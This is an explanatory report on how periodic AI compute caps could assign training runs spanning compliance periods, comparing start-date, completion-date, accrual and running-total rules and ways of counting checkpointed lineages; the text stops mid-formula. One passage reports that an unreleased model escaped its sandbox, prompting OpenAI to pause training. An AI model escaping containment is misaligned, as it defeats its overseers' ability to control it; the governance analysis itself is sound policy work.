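# Assigning long and continued AI training runs to compliance periods under compute caps

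## Compute caps, training runs and the boundary problem

A compute cap limits the amount of computation that a developer may use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Caps attract interest because outsiders can, at least in principle, measure computation, and because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. A cap may stay fixed, rise on a schedule, or renew every year or quarter. Caps that rise or renew need set dates for doing so. The compliance period is the interval over which the cap is checked, and the allowance is the amount of training computation that the cap permits in one period.

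A large training run can use thousands of chips for weeks or months, so it may begin in one compliance period and end in the next. Anyone who writes a periodic compute cap has to decide which period's cap the run counts toward, and that decision can determine whether a developer may train a given model at all.

### What training compute measures

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), one addition or multiplication of the kind AI chips perform. A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with a speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has traveled. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations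 per second, so it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that speed.

For language models there is a shortcut that needs no knowledge of the chips. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training consists of adjusting a very large set of numbers called parameters. For each token, each parameter costs about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about four more, as *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives from the matrix multiplications involved. That gives the standard approximation:

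training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This form of the formula applies to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models are instead "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters, so the formula counts only the active parameters.

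The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models, and its methods page, *Estimation*, also describes how to calculate a training run's compute from its hardware use. This method multiplies the chip-time by the chip's peak speed and by the fraction of that speed the run achieved, typically 30–50% for large runs. OpenAI reported training its image model iGPT-L for roughly 2,500 V100-days, or days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip. At a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed 30% utilization, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

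Calculating compute from chip-time makes it easier to apply a periodic cap because each chip-day has a date. The parameter formula gives a single figure for the whole run, so splitting it at New Year requires a log of how many tokens the model had processed by the end of December 31. This difference matters little when only the total is needed.

Neither method gives outsiders a very precise estimate. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of a factor of three in either direction, even for estimates in its most reliable category. A developer with complete logs should be able to measure compute far more precisely, but an outsider working from published details could not tell whether a run had exceeded its allowance by 10%.

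### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and gains most of its general knowledge. Developers may later resume this large-scale training on an existing model, perhaps with newer or more specialized data, which is called continued pretraining. Fine-tuning uses smaller sets of examples to teach a particular task or manner of responding. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this as the stage that teaches Anthropic's models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants, among other things.

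During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the current values of its parameters) from which training can resume. A checkpoint protects a run against hardware failure, and it can also serve as the starting point for one or more other models. Anyone who starts from a checkpoint benefits from all the compute used to produce it without repeating that computation.

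Later training stages have quickly come to matter more to a model's compute total. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining. They argued that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to pretraining compute, that the known statistical relations between compute and performance describe pretraining, and that it would be impractical to re-measure a model each time a downstream company fine-tuned it. The first argument has since weakened. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written in 2025 with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, put pretraining at 90–99% of training compute when European legislators drafted the AI Act. By 2025, however, compute for reasoning-focused reinforcement learning was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Reinforcement learning cannot keep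 growing that fast once it uses much of a developer's hardware, but a single tenfold increase is enough to raise it from a tenth of pretraining compute to the same level.

The later stages can also improve a model more per operation. Epoch AI compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built by giving GPT-4o extra reasoning training that used less than 10% of the original pretraining compute. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. Some of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer before it answered, but the comparison still suggests that a modest amount of training on top of an old checkpoint can produce a markedly stronger model. A cap that counts only new compute will register very little compute for such a model.

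Some of the compute used to develop a model goes into training or running other models. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and the student's compute total excludes the compute used for the teacher. Developers also use one model to write training text for another. For Microsoft's phi-4, Epoch AI estimated that generating this text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Whoever defines training compute for a cap has to specify whether these operations count, and for which model.

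### Spending caps and size ceilings

The phrase "compute cap" covers two limits that work differently at the boundary between compliance periods. A spending cap limits all the training compute a developer uses in a period, across every model, including experiments and abandoned runs. A size ceiling limits the compute used to train any one model, and it may rise from period to period.

Suppose a developer trains the 70-billion-parameter model above on 10,000 A100 chips at 40% utilization. The run takes about 58 days. If it starts on December 1, the developer uses about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of the year and the remaining 3.0 × 10^24 in January.

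Suppose the developer is subject to a cap of 5 × 10^24 FLOP per calendar year and does no other training. The run is lawful if its compute is counted in the year it is used, but it violates the cap if all 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP are counted in one year. The dispute is about how much compute to assign to each period.

If the spending cap were replaced with a size ceiling of 5 × 10^24 FLOP for first-year models and 8 × 10^24 FLOP for second-year models, the run's compute would not need to be divided between the years. The finished model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, however that compute is assigned. Whether it complies depends on which year's ceiling applies, because it is too large for the first year's and comfortably within the second's.

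Most of the published numbers are ceilings on the size of a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and their verification. Four of them name thresholds, with outright prohibitions starting between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP of training compute, and one adds a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training (everything after pretraining). The essay *Keep the Future Human* gives 10^27 FLOP as an example of a training limit. If a ceiling never changes, the dates of a training run matter only when the ceiling first takes effect.

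If the compute ceiling rises every period, the boundary problem recurs every period, and the faster the ceiling rises, the more a developer gains from having a run assigned to the later period. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a forum post, proposes a limit modeled on the 2°C climate goal: training runs would grow by less than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 58%, until 2050. Actual growth has been much faster. Training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which is a factor of about four a year. If the ceiling rose once a year at the proposed rate, a model assigned to January could use about 58% more compute than one assigned to the previous December. If the ceiling followed the historical trend, the January model could use about four times as much.

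How runs are assigned to compliance periods matters in practice only if the cap is low enough to restrict them. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's figure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, reinforcement learning included. A commenter replied that the largest of the 2026 models may well have used more. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would not restrict models below 10^26 FLOP, whichever year they were assigned to.

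Spending caps are rarer in the literature, though related measures exist. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper argues for regulating companies instead of individual models, and suggests annual spending on AI research or compute as one possible trigger for regulation. This trigger would apply to one developer's spending over one year, as a spending cap should, but it wouldn't limit that spending. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research.

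An annual cap on a developer's compute use also needs to count more than the usual estimates do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that estimates of a model's training compute typically cover only the final pretraining run and leave out earlier test runs. That convention makes sense for describing a model, but under an annual cap it would exempt a good part of the compute the developer used that year.

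A third approach is to cap hardware capacity instead of total operations, a distinction made in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). A hardware cap applies at every moment, so runs do not need to be assigned to compliance periods. However, developers can still run their permitted hardware for longer. A cluster held to 10^19 FLOP/s could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in a year. Either kind of cap may also have limited effect on algorithmic innovation. According to the paper, even a cap at the compute used for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the algorithmic innovations it catalogs.

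### Where limits on growth came from

The idea of limiting growth rather than size entered public debate largely through OpenAI, which published *Planning for AGI and beyond* in early 2023. The company favored a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than humans, arguing that people and institutions need time to adapt and that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. It wrote that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute" used for new models, but did not specify a figure, period or date.

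A few weeks later, on March 22, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quoted that sentence and replied, "That point is now." But the open letter requested something different, a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. This amounts to a fixed size cap for that period, measured by capability rather than compute. It called for the pause to begin immediately, which on a plain reading would have stopped runs already under way.

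In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever introduced a yearly period in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, suggesting that leading developers might collectively agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to "a certain rate per year." Their limit applied to capability rather than compute, which they mentioned mainly as something an international inspectorate could track. A developer uses compute day by day, so a regulator can divide it between two years. It is hard to see what dividing a capability would mean, so a capability limit would have to work like a size ceiling, with a date for each model.

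Three years later, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) raised the subject again with much broader support inside the industry. In this statement, employees of frontier AI companies warn that automated AI research could advance capabilities faster than anyone can understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing progress, which they say the world now lacks. They want the option to slow down, but do not ask anyone to do so now. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the first count of signatories on July 28, along with official endorsements from Anthropic and OpenAI. The list has since grown to 1,386. Sutskever, who now heads Safe Superintelligence, added in a personal comment that a bad implementation could make things worse. Several pledges and proposals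 have followed, including the limits based on prediction error that Kaplan discusses.

No law in force gives developers a compute allowance per year or per quarter. Laws that mention amounts of training compute, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act, use them to identify models that carry extra duties, and a developer that meets those duties may cross the line as often as it likes. In 2026 OpenAI was still calling on governments to establish shared bars for when development should slow or stop. So no regulator has yet had to assign a real training run to a compliance period under a periodic allowance, and evidence about how to do it has to come from formal analysis, existing compute thresholds, voluntary pledges, training practice, and fields such as tax and environmental law that have long had to date projects lasting several years.

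### Three questions for a periodic cap

We assume throughout that a developer cannot carry unused allowance into the next period or borrow from a future one. Dates therefore matter a great deal, because if compute is assigned to the wrong period, the developer cannot cover it with allowance from the right one.

The first question is whether a run that crosses a period boundary, as the December run does, belongs to the period in which it began, the period in which it ended, or partly to each.

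The second concerns training that continues from a checkpoint. Say that in March the same developer adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of continued pretraining to its finished model. The resulting model has taken 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about three quarters of it in the earlier run. A spending cap would naturally count only the new compute, but a size ceiling that did the same would miss most of the compute used to train the model.

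The third is when to treat several declared runs as one effort. The developer could have stopped its original run halfway, saved a checkpoint, and declared the rest as a new project. Each half would use about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, below a per-run ceiling of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the finished model would be the same. Splitting the run this way evades the ceiling unless the rule has a test for recognizing that the two runs are one. It doesn't help against a cap on total compute if both halves fall in the same period, because the cap adds them together.

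## Charging a run by its start date, its completion date or its use over time

A regulator can charge a run to the period in which it began, to the period in which it ended, or partly to each. It can also charge the run to no period and instead compare the run's total so far with the ceiling in force on each day. Published thresholds give little guidance on this choice, since none of those collected in *How to Catch a GPU* is an allowance per period. Simple arithmetic, though, shows large differences between the rules.

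### The four rules in symbols

Let r(t) be the rate at which a run uses compute at time t. The run starts at time s and ends at time e. By time t it has used

U(t) = ∫ r(x) dx, taken from x = s to x = t

and its final total is C = U(e). Period k has the limit A_k, and A(t) means the limit of whichever period contains t. The conditions for compliance are:

- **Start-date rule:** C ≤ A(s). The whole run has to fit the limit of the period in which it began.
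- **Completion-date rule:** C ≤ A(e). The whole run has to fit the limit of the period in which it ended.
- **Accrual rule:** for every period k, the compute used between the beginning and the end of that period is at most A_k.
- **Running-total rule:** U(t) ≤ A(t) at every moment from s to e.

A_k can stand for either a spending cap or a size ceiling. The start-date and completion-date rules work with both, while accrual suits spending caps and the running-total rule suits size ceilings.

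Two proposals come close to these rules. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) suggests tradable annual FLOP allowances, modeled on carbon allowances, but only for inference (running finished models for consumers). It excludes training on the grounds that a blanket cap on AI development would harm research. Because inference goes on all year, the natural method is accrual, which charges compute as it is used. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* contains something like a running-total rule, under which no model may exist in a given year if its total training compute exceeds that year's limit. This is slightly stricter than the condition above because it also covers models that finished training years earlier, but the difference matters only if the limit falls.

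### One run under each rule

Suppose the limit is 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP in 2027 and 2.0 × 10^27 in 2028. A developer uses 0.3 × 10^27 FLOP a month from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2028, for a total of 1.8 × 10^27, and trains nothing else. Only the proportions between these amounts matter. The figures for this example below are in units of 10^27 FLOP.

Under the start-date rule, all 1.8 counts toward 2027, so the developer exceeds the 2027 limit by 0.8 even though it used only 0.9 that year.

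The completion-date rule charges all 1.8 to 2028, where it fits and leaves 0.2 for other runs that finish that year. The run uses none of the 2027 allowance, so the developer could have completed another run of 1.0 by December 2027.

Accrual charges 0.9 to each year. That leaves 0.1 in 2027, which expires, and 1.1 in 2028.

The run also complies with the running-total rule. Its total is 0.9 on December 31, just under the 2027 ceiling of 1.0. It exceeds 1.0 around January 10, but the ceiling has risen to 2.0 by then.

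Moving the same six-month run along the calendar separates the rules further.

| Run begins | Start-date | Completion-date | Accrual | Running-total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| August 1, 2027 | Breach | Complies | Breach | Breach |
| October 1, 2027 | Breach | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| January 1, 2028 | Complies | Complies | Complies | Complies |

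Under the completion-date rule, the developer can lawfully start the run as early as July 2 and have its finished model on January 1. Under accrual or the running-total rule, the earliest start is about September 21, and the model is finished in late March. Under the start-date rule, the earliest start is January 1, and the model is finished at the end of June. With identical limits, the choice of timing rule can therefore shift the model's completion by the full length of the run.

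For size ceilings, the start-date rule is always the strictest of the three and the completion-date rule the loosest, as long as the ceiling never falls. A run that fits the ceiling at its start will also fit every later ceiling, so any run that passes the start-date rule passes the running-total rule. The running-total rule includes a check when the run ends, so any run that passes it also passes the completion-date rule. If the ceiling never rises, the start-date rule is the loosest and the other two give the same answer, because a run that fits the last and lowest ceiling also fitted all the earlier ones.

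Accrual's place in this order depends on what else the developer does. If the developer in the illustration had spent 0.2 on other models in 2027, its total for the year would have been 1.1, which would have broken the spending cap. The other models would not have changed this model's running total.

### What developers gain when limits rise

Under a start-date rule, a developer planning a large run late in the year gains by waiting. A run that starts on December 31, 2027 may use 1.0 in total, while one that starts a day later may use 2.0. The incentive is strongest for runs that are too large for the current year, because the developer would otherwise have to train a smaller model.

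However, a developer that waits loses time to its competitors. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the company's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei gave security and alignment as the main reasons, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that considers six weeks substantial probably wouldn't delay a run from July to January just to get a higher limit, unless the run could not otherwise go ahead. It could easily decide to wait if the run were due to start in November.

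The same case shows why regulators could not easily police tactical waiting by asking developers to explain their delays. Anthropic moved a start date across New Year for reasons unrelated to a compute cap. Under a start-date rule with a rising limit, the delay would also have given the company a larger allowance, and a regulator who knew only the dates could not have told a safety delay from a tactical one. This is a limited problem, because the start-date rule doesn't depend on motive.

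Under a completion-date rule, a developer gains by starting early and finishing just after the boundary. It could do 1.7 of the 1.8 in 2027 and the last 0.1 in early January, and the whole run would count toward 2028. The end of a run is also easier to adjust than its beginning. A developer that finishes ahead of schedule in December can hold the model back for a short final round of training in January. By then it has done nearly all the training that the 2027 limit was supposed to prevent.

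Both date rules also weaken the ban on carrying allowance forward and borrowing it. Suppose a developer's spending cap is 1.0 for 2027 and 2.0 for 2028. If runs are charged by start date, the developer can start a run of 1.0 on December 31, 2027, and do nearly all the computing in 2028. It can also use the full 2028 allowance on new runs, so its actual use in 2028 can approach 3.0. If runs are charged by completion date, use can approach 3.0 in 2027 instead, because runs that finish in January 2028 can use the 2028 allowance during 2027, on top of the 1.0 for runs that finish in 2027. Over many years, the totals still add up to the sum of the allowances. But use in 2027 can be nearly three times that year's allowance, which is a serious weakness if the cap is meant to limit how much training happens in any one year.

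Accrual gives developers much less reason to shift a run's dates. Shifting a run by one day moves only one day's compute from one year to the other, about 0.01 in the illustration, whereas under either date rule the same shift can move all 1.8. The main distortion under accrual comes from the expiry of unused allowance, which gives a developer with 0.1 left in December a reason to use it before New Year, even on work of little value. Accrual also needs dated records of compute use, such as Dean and Larsen's proposed log of chip-hours for every workload.

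The running-total rule lets a developer start a run at any time, as long as it stops at the ceiling. If the illustrative run began on September 1, it would reach 1.0 around December 10. The developer could save a checkpoint, use the chips for other work for three weeks, and resume on January 1. It has reason to delay only the part of the run above the current ceiling, so this rule disrupts its plans less than the start-date rule does.

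A size ceiling could also rise a little every day instead of once a year, which would remove most of the reward for waiting. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, written shortly after GPT-4's release, estimates the model's training compute at 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It calculates that under the proposed target, with a ceiling that rises continuously, OpenAI would have released GPT-4 on March 29, 2029. The post also lists yearly limits, and the 2029 limit of 2.51 × 10^25 FLOP is too low for GPT-4. Under those limits, OpenAI would have had to wait until January 1, 2030, nine months later. A ceiling that doubles smoothly over a year rises by about 0.2% a day, so a developer would gain little by shifting a run's date by one day.

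One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* avoids calendar boundaries in a different way. Companies could use a model for AI research and development only if it finished training at least some number of months earlier, perhaps nine. The waiting period runs from each model's own completion date, so finishing in January instead of December brings no advantage. Developers would want the completion date to be as early as possible, so disputes would probably be about whether later fine-tuning restarts the waiting period.

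### When limits fall or first take effect

A compute limit may also need to fall. Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving regulatory thresholds in both directions. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which favors lowering a threshold. Two other possibilities favor raising it. Models above the threshold may prove less risky than regulators expected, and cheaper computing may bring in many smaller companies for which the rules are a heavy burden.

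If the illustrative limits are reversed, so that 2027 has 2.0 and 2028 has 1.0, the October run complies under the start-date rule because its 1.8 fits within 2027's limit. It breaks the completion-date rule because 1.8 exceeds 2028's limit. Under the running-total rule, it is lawful until around January 10, when its total passes 1.0 and the developer has to stop with about half of the planned training done. Accrual still charges 0.9 to each year, so the run complies.

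A start-date rule with a falling limit gives developers a reason to start as many large runs as they can before the limit drops. This incentive is strongest when a law is about to take effect, because until then there is effectively no limit. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives an example of how a government might begin a halt, in which the US executive branch asks companies to cease "any new AI training runs" that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The word "new" makes this a start-date test. A developer that hears of the order in advance could begin a run the day before and, on a literal reading, continue it to any size. Starting a run takes little compute if a few hours of training count as a start, so the order would need to define "new" so that a token start does not exempt a run.

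Other rules make developers rush in different ways. Before a completion-date limit takes effect, developers try to finish their runs, or declare them finished at whatever point they have reached. Before an accrual limit takes effect, they do as much computing as possible while it doesn't count toward the limit, including work that may not count as training. The AI Futures Project warns that, under a pause, companies might generate training data early and save it for later.

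The effect of a new running-total limit depends on whether compute from before the law counts. If it does, a run that has already used 1.3 when a limit of 1.0 takes effect must stop immediately. If the count starts at zero on that day, the run can use another 1.0 on top of the 1.3.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes an intermediate treatment. Its draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and classes any further training of an AI created before the treaty as post-training, which it limits to 10^23 FLOP. A developer that rushed to complete a very large model before the treaty took effect could keep it, but each later run on it could use only a tenth of the compute allowed for a new model. This reduces the value of rushing without requiring anyone to delete a model. The treatment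 of a run that is half finished when the treaty takes effect is less clear, because it depends on whether a partly trained model counts as "created".

The same draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body change the thresholds immediately if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. A sudden reduction leaves developers no time to rush to start runs under the old threshold. But under a start-date rule, it would not affect runs already in progress, which are likely to be the ones that matter in an emergency. A running-total rule would stop those runs as soon as their compute use was above the new ceiling.

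Developers can also influence the ceiling before it exists. If negotiators base the first ceiling on the largest model that exists when they reach agreement, parties that want a looser ceiling gain by prolonging the talks. The 0.2 OOMs post raises this problem and avoids it by anchoring the ceiling to January 1, 2022, more than a year before the post was written. A commenter objected that such a ceiling would have little chance of being adopted, because every developer without its own GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029. Both points seem right, since an early anchor removes the reward for delay but also puts existing models over the ceiling on the first day.

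### Overruns, pauses and abandoned runs

The start-date rule has a practical weakness, because the regulator has to compare C with A(s) at the start, when C is still a forecast. Heim and Koessler are fairly optimistic about such forecasts, since a developer can estimate training compute from the model's design and the amount of data, and has good reason to do so carefully when a run may need tens of thousands of chips. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues relies on these forecasts. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, the technical body must receive the code, the data and an estimate of total compute before training begins, and it approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during training. Forecasts are probably less reliable for reinforcement learning, where developers may decide how long to continue by watching the results.

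Suppose a developer declares a run of 0.9 and starts it on December 1, 2027, under the original limits of 1.0 and 2.0. At the end of February the model is still improving, so the developer trains it for another month. Around March 10, 2028, the total passes 1.0, and the run breaks the 2027 limit more than two months after that year ended. A regulator that judges runs by their declared size has no way to deal with the excess, while one that judges them by their final size has to reopen the 2027 accounts.

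A simpler approach is to make the declared size binding, so that the developer has to stop there or get permission to continue. Developers would then declare more than they expected to need. Under a cap on total compute, the extra would use up allowance that the developer could have given to other runs, but under a ceiling on the size of each run there is no such drawback, and every developer might as well declare the maximum.

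Under a completion-date rule, an overrun can change which limit the regulator applies to a run. If limits are rising, a run that is too large for 2027 can become lawful by finishing late. If they are falling, a week's delay from broken hardware can put a lawful run in breach. Overruns cause less trouble under the other two rules. Accrual charges the extra compute to the period in which the developer uses it, and the running-total rule lets the developer continue until it reaches the ceiling.

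Long pauses do happen. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The draft treaty would also let the technical body halt a run that shows worrying capabilities until it considers the run safe to continue.

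Accrual can penalize a developer for pausing. Suppose the limits are again reversed, at 2.0 in 2027 and 1.0 in 2028, and the developer stops the October run for safety reasons from December 1 to the end of February. It has used 0.6 in 2027 and still needs 1.2, which is more than the whole 2028 allowance. If it had continued, it would have used 0.9 in each year and complied. It cannot use December's unused allowance in 2028 because of the ban on carrying allowance forward. A completion-date rule has a similar problem when a pause pushes the end of a run into a year with a lower limit.

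Under the start-date rule, a pause doesn't change the period a run is charged to. A developer could therefore start several runs before a limit falls, pause them all, and resume them years later under the old limit. To prevent this, the rule would need to set a maximum idle time, after which a resumed run counts as a new one.

Abandoned runs are a problem mainly for the completion-date rule. If the developer in the illustration abandons the run at the end of February, it has used 1.5. Accrual charges 0.9 of this to 2027 and 0.6 to 2028, while a start-date rule charges all 1.5 to 2027. A completion-date rule charges nothing, because the run has no completion date e. A developer could exploit this by never declaring a run complete while using or even selling its saved checkpoints.

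Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the figures were 22.6% and 12.3% over slightly later periods. The rest of the spending included experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released.

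These figures don't measure how much compute goes into abandoned runs. Many experiments run to completion, and a completion-date rule that covered every run would count them. The estimates are also in dollars, and Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to get fewer operations out of each chip than final runs do. But if "completion" meant the release of a model, the rule would miss most of the spending at all three companies and count the rest late. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, because companies pay for compute several months before the public sees the result.

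A completion-date rule needs a substitute date for runs that never formally end. The regulator could treat a run as complete when the developer first deploys the model, or after a set number of days without training. The second option works poorly with safety pauses, because a long enough pause would legally end a run that the developer still intended to resume.

### Why accrual does not limit the size of a model

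Accrual avoids most of these difficulties, but it limits only how much compute a developer uses in each year, so the developer can still put any number of years of compute into the same model.

Suppose the allowance grows by a factor g every year, and the developer gives its entire allowance to a single run for n years. The run complies in every year. By the end of year n it has used the latest allowance A_n, plus the previous year's, which was A_n/g, plus A_n/g² from the year before that, and so on. Dividing the total by A_n gives

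1 + 1/g + 1/g² + … + 1/g^(n−1) = [g/(g−1)] × (1 − 1/g^n)

As n grows, the last factor approaches 1, so the run approaches g/(g−1) times the current allowance. This limit is twice the current allowance if the allowance doubles every year and six times if it grows by 20% a year.

| Yearly growth factor g | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.83 | 2.53 | 3.59 | 6 |
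| 1.58 | 1.63 | 2.03 | 2.45 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.94 | 2 |
| 5.3 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.2 |

The growth factor of 1.58 comes from the 0.2 OOMs post. The factor of 5.3 is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the training compute of frontier models grew each year from 2010 to May 2024. When the allowance grows that fast, old allowances are so small beside the current one that accumulating them in one model adds little. The gap between a run's total and the current allowance is widest for slow-growing caps, which a regulator would choose if it wanted to hold developers back. If the allowance is constant, the run's total has no upper limit and reaches n times the allowance after n years. If the allowance halves every year, the run's total after three years is seven times the allowance then in force.

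Shorter compliance periods do not help. If quarterly allowances double over a year, a run's total compute can approach 6.3 times the latest quarterly allowance, which is still twice the sum of the last four. With very short periods, accrual becomes a limit on r(t), much like the strict limits of 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second in two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. Such limits leave a developer free to train for longer.

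In practice, a single uninterrupted run is unlikely to get near these upper limits. Epoch AI gives economic reasons to think that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. A nine-month run touches at most two calendar years, so it can use at most 1 + 1/g times the later allowance, the figure in the table's two-year column. Few developers would also put a whole year's allowance into one run. A run given 20% of each year's allowance would approach 1.2 times the current allowance at g = 1.2, and 0.4 times at g = 2, as it continued over many years. However, a tight cap would give developers a reason to concentrate their compute on fewer models, and training that continues from earlier checkpoints can accumulate compute over many years without any single run being long.

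The running-total rule has the reverse weakness. Under a ceiling of 1.0, a developer could train ten models of 1.0 in the same year and use 10.0 in all. A regulator can limit both by applying accrual to a cap on yearly compute use and the running-total rule to a separate ceiling on model size. The two limits need not be equal. If the 2027 cap were 1.0 and the size ceiling 0.5, for instance, a developer could train two models of the maximum size.

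The table compares the rules on four points. "Limit" means the allowance under a spending cap, or the ceiling under a size ceiling.

| Rule | What must the developer know at the start? | What can it gain by delaying, if limits rise? | Does the rule limit model size? | What happens to abandoned runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-date | The run's final size | The start: one day can move the whole run to a higher limit | Yes, to the limit at the start, if the final size counts | Their compute counts toward the period in which they began |
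| Completion-date | The final size, the end date and the limit at that time | The finish: one day can move the whole run to a higher limit | Yes, to the limit at the end, but only once the run is complete | They escape the limit unless the rule supplies a substitute end date |
| Accrual | The allowance left in the current period | Only the compute moved: one day's delay shifts one day's use | No: a continuing run can approach g/(g−1) times the current allowance | Their compute counts in the periods in which the developer used it |
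| Running-total | The current ceiling, and later ceilings if the run will need them | The part of the run above the current ceiling | Yes, at every moment of training | They use up no yearly allowance, but their total still counts if training resumes |

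## Counting earlier checkpoints and runs that belong to one effort

The four timing rules depend on agreement about where a run begins. The starting point is clear when training begins from random weights. But a run that starts from a checkpoint builds on earlier training, and a regulator has to decide whether to count the earlier compute too. Much of the training near the frontier now raises this question. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from ever larger pretraining runs to training existing pretrained models further with large amounts of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 resulted from that shift.

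### Three ways to count a continued model

Let P be the compute behind the starting checkpoint and N the new compute. The regulator could count:

- **New compute only:** N.
- **Full lineage compute:** P + N.
- **New compute up to a set fraction:** N if it is below some fraction f of P, and P + N otherwise.

Counting only new compute suits a spending cap, but under a size ceiling it lets a model grow without limit. With a ceiling of 2.0 (figures without a unit in this section are again in 10^27 FLOP), a developer could train a model to 2.0, save a checkpoint, declare a new run of 2.0 from it, and repeat the process.

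The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues still takes the new-compute approach for models that predate the treaty, because governments can stop large modifications to those models but cannot stop people from using them. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many with public weights. The draft's definitions do not add successive runs together, so five runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each stay under its limit of 10^23 but total 4.5 × 10^23. Inspectors have to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP and could refuse the later ones, but smaller runs need no approval. The draft does forbid parties to split up their chips to evade its hardware rules, and a similar clause for training runs would narrow this gap.

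Full lineage compute suits a size ceiling because it measures all the training behind the finished model, however many runs that took. But a developer whose model is exactly at the ceiling could not train it any further, even for an afternoon of fine-tuning to correct a fault. Full counting can also encourage waste. A developer with an old base model made with worse methods might start again from scratch to use the whole ceiling for new training, even though continuing from the old model would have used less compute.

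The fraction rule is meant to spare small updates. The European Commission uses a fraction of one third in a related test for companies that modify other companies' models. With f = 1/3 and P = 1.0, a fine-tuning run of 0.01 counts as 0.01, and a continuation of 0.4 counts as 1.4. A continuation of 0.33, just below the threshold, counts as only 0.33, so a developer near the ceiling has a strong reason to stop there. The rule in effect raises the ceiling by a third, since a model already at a ceiling of 2.0 can gain almost 0.67 more.

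Repetition makes this worse if the regulator compares each run only with its immediate parent. A developer that adds slightly less than a third each time can take a base of 1.0 to about 1.33, 1.78, 2.37 and 3.16 in four steps, and no single step counts as more than 0.79. The regulator can fix this by adding up all the training since the last model it counted in full and comparing that sum with the fraction.

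### Lineage compute on a family tree

Lineage compute covers all the training behind a model, including that of the checkpoints it descends from, and counts each part once. To calculate it, draw a family tree of the training and cut every run into stretches, at the points where another run branches off or two models join. Write c(v) for the compute of stretch v, and S(m) for the set of stretches whose results went into model m. Then

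L(m) = Σ c(v), summed over every stretch v in S(m)

Developers can merge two models by combining their weights, for example by averaging them, which takes very little compute compared with training. The set for the merged model contains every stretch that is in either parent's set. If the parents are a and b, this gives

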